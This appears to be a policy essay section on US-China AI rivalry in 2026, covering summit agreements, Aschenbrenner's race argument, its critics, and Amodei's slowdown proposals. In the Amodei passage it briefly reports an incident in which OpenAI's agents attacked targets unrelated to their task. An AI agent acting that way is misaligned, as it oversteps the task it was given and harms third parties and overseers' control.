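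China might be concentrating on cheap, widely used AI because it prefers to, or because it lacks the chips for anything else. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the pattern to both industry constraints and government policy. One way to distinguish preference from constraint is to look at what China does when it can get better chips. Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been few Chinese orders for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the contest within a few years would probably want every H200 it could buy. Beijing seems willing to accept slower progress now in return for independence later, but a government preparing for a longer race could make the same choice.

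On balance, some of China's leading companies are racing to build superintelligence, while the state has prioritized AI adoption and self-reliance. Those priorities could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. They would already have capable developers and a growing chip industry to call on.

### What the summits achieved

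Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their meetings between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start talks on AI between their governments. These would be the first under Trump, after one round under Joe Biden in Geneva in May 2024, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials also discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, in exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive.

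The September summit produced the firmest result. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the channel is not limited to systems far beyond human ability. China's State Council published an almost identical text that used "AI" instead, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using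 the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, though he referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at others only to major operations. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no military agreement. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, says the two sides agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that does not appear in the Chinese account.

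Both governments endorse human control in principle, but only the American side has described a commitment on military AI. If Beijing confirmed that commitment, it would go well beyond the one Xi and Biden made in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

### What would make reassurance believable

Xi and Trump made many friendly gestures when they met in Shenzhen, on the same day that the American rule on rented compute took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but this gives little reassurance to planners who must think beyond January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

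Such gestures prove little because a government with aggressive aims could make them just as easily. Suppose an American official thinks China is as likely to want dominance as to want only security. Suppose also that a China seeking only security would agree to an incident channel 95% of the time, and one seeking dominance 90% of the time. The agreement should then raise the official's estimate that China wants only security from 50% to just 51%.

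Suppose a security-seeking Chinese government would admit foreign inspectors to its largest data centres 60% of the time, and a dominance-seeking one 10%. If China admits them, the official's estimate that it seeks security should rise to 86%. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, restraint is the better choice once the chance that the rival will hold back passes two-thirds, so inspections could change American policy where the channel could not, provided that a China that felt secure would hold back. If China turns the inspectors away, the estimate should fall to 31%. That lower estimate might be mistaken, since a peaceful government could refuse because inspectors might steal its secrets.

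Montgomery argues that a state can safely reveal peaceful motives only when outsiders can tell offence from defence, which suggests that convincing signals about AI will usually be risky. China could allow independent checks that chips sold to civilian firms stay with those firms, and it would lose most from such checks if it were diverting the chips. The United States could fix the limits of its export controls in an agreement that would be awkward to break. Xiao similarly proposes that both countries name the areas too sensitive for cooperation and stop expanding them. Washington gave up more by allowing H200 sales than it would have by issuing a communiqué, but Beijing could see the decision as commerce rather than reassurance because the US government would take a share of the proceeds.

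The side that is behind also finds it easier to call for restraint. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the September summit while Trump resisted curbs. Xi may have been sincere, but limits on the most advanced AI would bind American companies first, so a Chinese government that wanted dominance might have made the same request.

The incident channel could be useful even if it builds no trust. In Xiao and colleagues' collection, Xiao Qian warns that governments may struggle to tell a malfunctioning AI system from a deliberate attack. A quick, truthful call could prevent that confusion even if neither side learned anything about the other's long-term aims. If a government used the channel to admit an embarrassing failure, its later messages would be easier to believe.

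### Ambition and misreading

The first test is whether both sides mainly want security, and there is a substantial case that China does not. Its 2017 AI plan, published five years before the chip controls, aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 and to use AI for leaps in military capability. Beijing wants a world-class military by the middle of the century and has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. Military-civil fusion can also serve as cover. Kot quotes the scholar Yoram Evron, who observed that imports by civilian companies could help China get round foreign restrictions while hiding its military intentions. On this reading, Beijing loses nothing by talking and its chipmakers gain time to catch up, while any chips Washington concedes add to Chinese power that it has reason to fear.

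Qi Haotian, a contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, gives this argument unexpected support. Qi argues that the military AI competition is not simply a security dilemma, because both countries hope to use the technology to change the status quo in their own favour.

Qi's point applies to both countries, so an official in Beijing could make much the same case against Washington. The United States already leads in compute, yet its officials have asked for the largest lead they can get, and its 2025 AI plan had "Winning the Race" in its title. Washington extended the controls to rented chips even though China had suspended its mineral ban. If Chinese officials conclude that restraint invites pressure, they are applying the deterrence model to the United States.

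Neither government clearly passes this test. The deterrence reading of China is strongest on Taiwan, where the two sides' aims conflict and military AI could affect the outcome of a war. It is weaker on superintelligence, because Beijing's plans and its apparent lack of interest in the H200 do not look like an all-out bid for a decisive advantage. Wanting to lead in AI also does not mean planning aggression. But the lead American officials want would leave China insecure even if they want it only for defence.

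On the second test, both sides misread each other to some extent. Americans who take Alibaba's ambitions for state policy probably overestimate how hard Beijing is pushing for superintelligence. In the summer of 2026, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had sought AI talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). Reading an offer to talk as weakness is the danger described in the deterrence model, and it could make American officials less willing to offer again.

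Much of the fear, however, is based on accurate information. The Chinese army buys AI from private companies, and American controls hold back Chinese firms that have no connection to the army. Better communication could correct the exaggerations, but the Chinese army would still benefit from civilian AI, and Chinese companies would still be short of chips.

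## Whether warnings of an AGI race help to cause one

*Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is one of the most widely read cases for an American race to superintelligence. His critics reply that such writing could help start the race he warns of. If they are right, the warnings are among the causes of the rivalry, even if they also describe it accurately.

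### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks this would hold even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage its forces, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. The comparison with Iraq is imperfect because the coalition had already built its better weapons, while a country with superintelligence would at first have mostly designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would soon build the factories, and that superhuman hacking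 might be enough without them.

He also thought that Americans underrated China. Its chipmakers could already produce at 7 nanometres, matching the process used for Nvidia's A100, and the same performance cost only about two to three times as much on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's. Making chips is a small part of a data centre's cost, so a determined government could afford the extra expense. Electricity might be the tighter limit, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the entire United States had. American algorithms could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but he thought laboratories guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal the algorithms or a finished model.

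None of this shows that Beijing wants to race. Aschenbrenner wrote that he did not know the Communist Party's intentions, and he described what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI". He still wanted Washington to assume "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort", arguing that visible leaps in AI would alert Beijing just as they would Americans, and that the party's record of repression made it unwise to count on its good behaviour. A government can reasonably plan for the worst, but if Beijing does the same, each side's preparations will seem to confirm the other's assumption.

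Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty because a country that broke it could win outright. The arms agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could overturn the balance with a secret crash programme. If a lead of a few months in AI were decisive, a country that cheated could overturn the balance. He would prefer an American lead of about two years, because the United States could use part of it for safety, for example by delaying for six months at a critical point. With a lead of two months, it would have "no margin at all for safety".

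Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it was clearly going to win the race. Washington would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and Beijing would accept safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. He thinks China would agree because it would have no better option, and he wants the offer partly to prevent a desperate attack. But Beijing would have to trust a promise from a country about to gain the power to break it. Aschenbrenner himself says that each side would then have a strong incentive to disable the other's computing clusters.

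### The forecast in late 2026

Aschenbrenner was right that China could stay close. In 2024 he ranked the best Chinese models with those of second-tier American laboratories, and noted that one had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a much smaller gap. On 3 December 2026, the best model whose weights anyone can download, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

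Other measures show China further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, so public tests may understate the gap. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

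China closed the gap somewhat differently from how Aschenbrenner expected. It has not outbuilt the United States, which still has several times as much compute. Chhabra (2025), a former technology adviser in Biden's White House, told the Senate that Chinese laboratories used distillation to make up for that shortage. Distillation is a milder version of the theft Aschenbrenner feared, because copying a model's answers does not require breaking into a laboratory. It is also better suited to following than to overtaking, because a developer cannot distil a model that its rival has not yet released.

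The small gap is a problem for Aschenbrenner's strategy, because three months is much closer to the two months he thought hopeless than to the two years he wanted. The American lead in compute could still become a longer lead in models if AI starts to build its own successors, but at the end of 2026 the United States did not appear to have the time he had planned to spend on safety. China also had not begun the national crash programme he told Americans to expect.

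### Whether a warning can wake a rival

Soon after *Situational Awareness* appeared, the political commentator Richard Hanania worried that the essay might make China focus on AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had raised this with Aschenbrenner. According to Hanania, Aschenbrenner admitted it was a tough trade-off and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read his work.

Hanania expected warnings of an AGI race to help cause one, but thought this missed the point. If American officials came to see AI mainly as a national security issue, Chinese officials would copy them, because governments often imitate their peers instead of working out what would serve their goals. His main example is genetic engineering. Some Americans expected China to engineer a smarter population, but after the scientist He Jiankui created a gene-edited baby and Western ethicists protested, China sent him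 to prison for three years. Hanania favored quietly improving security at the laboratories and avoiding talk of a race.

The best reply is that Beijing already had plenty of cues. The American chip controls, justified mainly on military grounds, came 20 months before the essay, and China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI in 2017. Trillion-dollar data centres would also be hard to miss, even if nobody wrote about them. Hanania's examples show that China sometimes takes up Western ideas, but not that it took up this one. He argues more convincingly that American policy would alarm Beijing more than an essay would.

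Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, doubts warnings that China was racing to build AGI. In a 2026 book chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of his co-authors, gives some of the evidence. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise compute, which a serious state programme to build AGI would need, and its five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI.

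"Almost entirely" is probably too strong, since the heads of Alibaba and DeepSeek have announced such goals themselves. A story can also be true regardless of who promotes it, and a government with a secret programme would be unlikely to announce it. Aschenbrenner forecast only that China would race once it saw what was at stake, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection is stronger against executives and politicians who say that the race has already begun.

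Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear to be racing, and see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons programmes. They also doubt that Washington is racing consistently, given its willingness to sell H200 chips. But they warn that China "may feel compelled to do so" if the story of a race takes hold. They identify no Chinese decision that the story has already changed, so their warning is also a forecast. Aschenbrenner thinks that progress in AI would set off a Chinese effort, while Rendall and colleagues think that American rhetoric could. A Chinese crash programme could therefore be cited in support of either forecast.

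### Whether the premises justify racing

Katzke and Futerman's warning that a race would invite an attack is harder for Aschenbrenner to answer, because it follows from his own premises. They see no safe way to avoid that danger. China might hold back if it did not understand the stakes, but then the United States would have nobody to race. Washington might try to hide the project, but such large data centres would be hard to conceal, and even the Manhattan Project leaked. China might wait because it expected to win, but that would mean a close race with no time for safety. Espionage would not remove the danger either, because China would erase the American lead if it could steal the work and would have more reason to attack if it could not.

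Their argument about losing control is similar. AI would give one country a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for others to catch up, and the faster it improved, the less time its developers would have to learn how to control it.

One reply is that real governments may be less alert than the well-informed, rational states in this argument. Rendall and colleagues, who also oppose a race, doubt that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction would attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looked harmless. They do not rule out an attack, because the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis and an AI that was visibly improving itself would be harder to dismiss.

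Another reply comes from an example in Katzke and Futerman's own paper. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if Washington does not, which it considers just as bad. Washington would then build, despite the danger to everyone. The case against racing therefore depends on whether an agreement could bring the 20% below 10%. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that a rival could observe from outside. They admit that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. Companies also use large data centres to serve customers, so inspectors who located the chips would still have to find out what they were doing.

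### From the race story to government policy

The idea of an AI race reached Washington well before Aschenbrenner wrote about it. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

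In 2021 a national commission on AI and security, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Jason Matheny, who had worked for the commission, was later one of the officials behind the October 2022 chip controls. The Cairo Review describes how general concern about the misuse of advanced AI turned in those years into concern that China might reach AGI first. Such ideas therefore probably influenced the controls, although *Situational Awareness* came too late to have done so.

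In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Aschenbrenner wanted something similar, but he may not have inspired the recommendation, and Altman had made the same comparison seven years earlier. Katzke and Futerman wrote in December 2024 that the idea had not yet had much effect on military or industrial policy. Most American politicians still wanted a general lead in technology, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

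The second Trump administration kept the language of a race but changed what counted as winning. Its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", while his colleague David Sacks said winning meant a world that runs on American technology. By that definition, selling chips to China could be a way for the United States to win.

### Slowing down at home while holding China back

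Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued for both slowing frontier AI development in the United States and keeping tight controls on China. His reasoning was once close to Aschenbrenner's. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, he suggested that if export controls put the United States two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on safety.

By September 2026 Amodei no longer wanted to wait for such a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a recent incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, showed what a more capable swarm might do. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack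 down on smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

In November Amodei outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including mandatory risk assessments, outside evaluators inside laboratories and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. He rejected a complete pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also repeated that Washington should coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

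Rhodium Group explains why this argument pairs a slowdown with export controls. If self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can obey them without risking its lead only if China slows down too. That lead is about three months, so an American delay of a year or two could put China in front. Chinese developers who rely on distillation would lose some speed as American models improved more slowly, but the rest of the slowdown would have to come from controls or an agreement, and the controls make an agreement harder to reach.

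Amodei's proposal would probably reduce the danger of rushing. American companies would start to slow down before they had a comfortable lead, and evaluators inside the laboratories could check that they did. Washington could build on those checks if it later wanted to prove its restraint to Beijing.

But the proposal would probably deepen the security dilemma. Beijing would see the United States slowing down by choice while forcing China to slow down too. Chinese officials could also point to Amodei's 2024 call, which Katzke and Futerman quote, for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* says that a cornered China would look for leverage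 elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

Supporters of the controls can reply that China will pursue its own chips whatever Washington does, so easing the rules would give up an advantage and gain little trust. They may be right. Washington could find out by offering to ease some controls in return for verifiable limits on Chinese AI. If Beijing refused a fair offer, the case for keeping the controls would be stronger.

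### Who gains, and how Beijing has responded

Warnings of a race can describe a spiral, feed it and make money for the people who issue them, all at the same time. Evidence that they make money is the easiest to find. Soon after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer. Palantir and Scale AI, whose leaders warned of China's military AI, won large Pentagon contracts. In 2024, when California was considering a bill to require safety tests for powerful models, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down.

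These interests are a reason to check the claims carefully, but they do not make the claims false. The interests also differ. OpenAI cited competition with China when it asked for fewer restrictions, Amodei wants more regulation at home, and Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Competition with China can be used to argue for all of these policies, so it is a poor guide to which of them is right.

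Aschenbrenner's description of a spiral is partly accurate. He understood that in a tight race each country would abandon caution for fear that the other would reach AGI first, and Chinese models have stayed close enough to American ones to make that fear plausible. But the two governments are not clearly in that race yet, so the most dangerous part of his account remains a forecast.

The evidence that such writing feeds a spiral is weaker. In the summer of 2025, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark about a government document, but it suggests that American talk of a race could do harm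 by weakening Chinese advocates of restraint.

Beijing has noticed this writing. Its commerce ministry criticised Amodei's September essay, as Stan reported, and the state-run Global Times attacked it too, according to Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026). But there is no good evidence that any Chinese policy was a response to such writing. China's chip funds and its ambition to lead in AI both predate Aschenbrenner's essay. An indirect effect is more plausible, in which fear of a Chinese AGI helped to produce American controls and Beijing then reacted to them. The evidence would be much stronger if China launched a programme to pool its compute for AGI soon after the United States did, and its planners cited the American programme as their reason.
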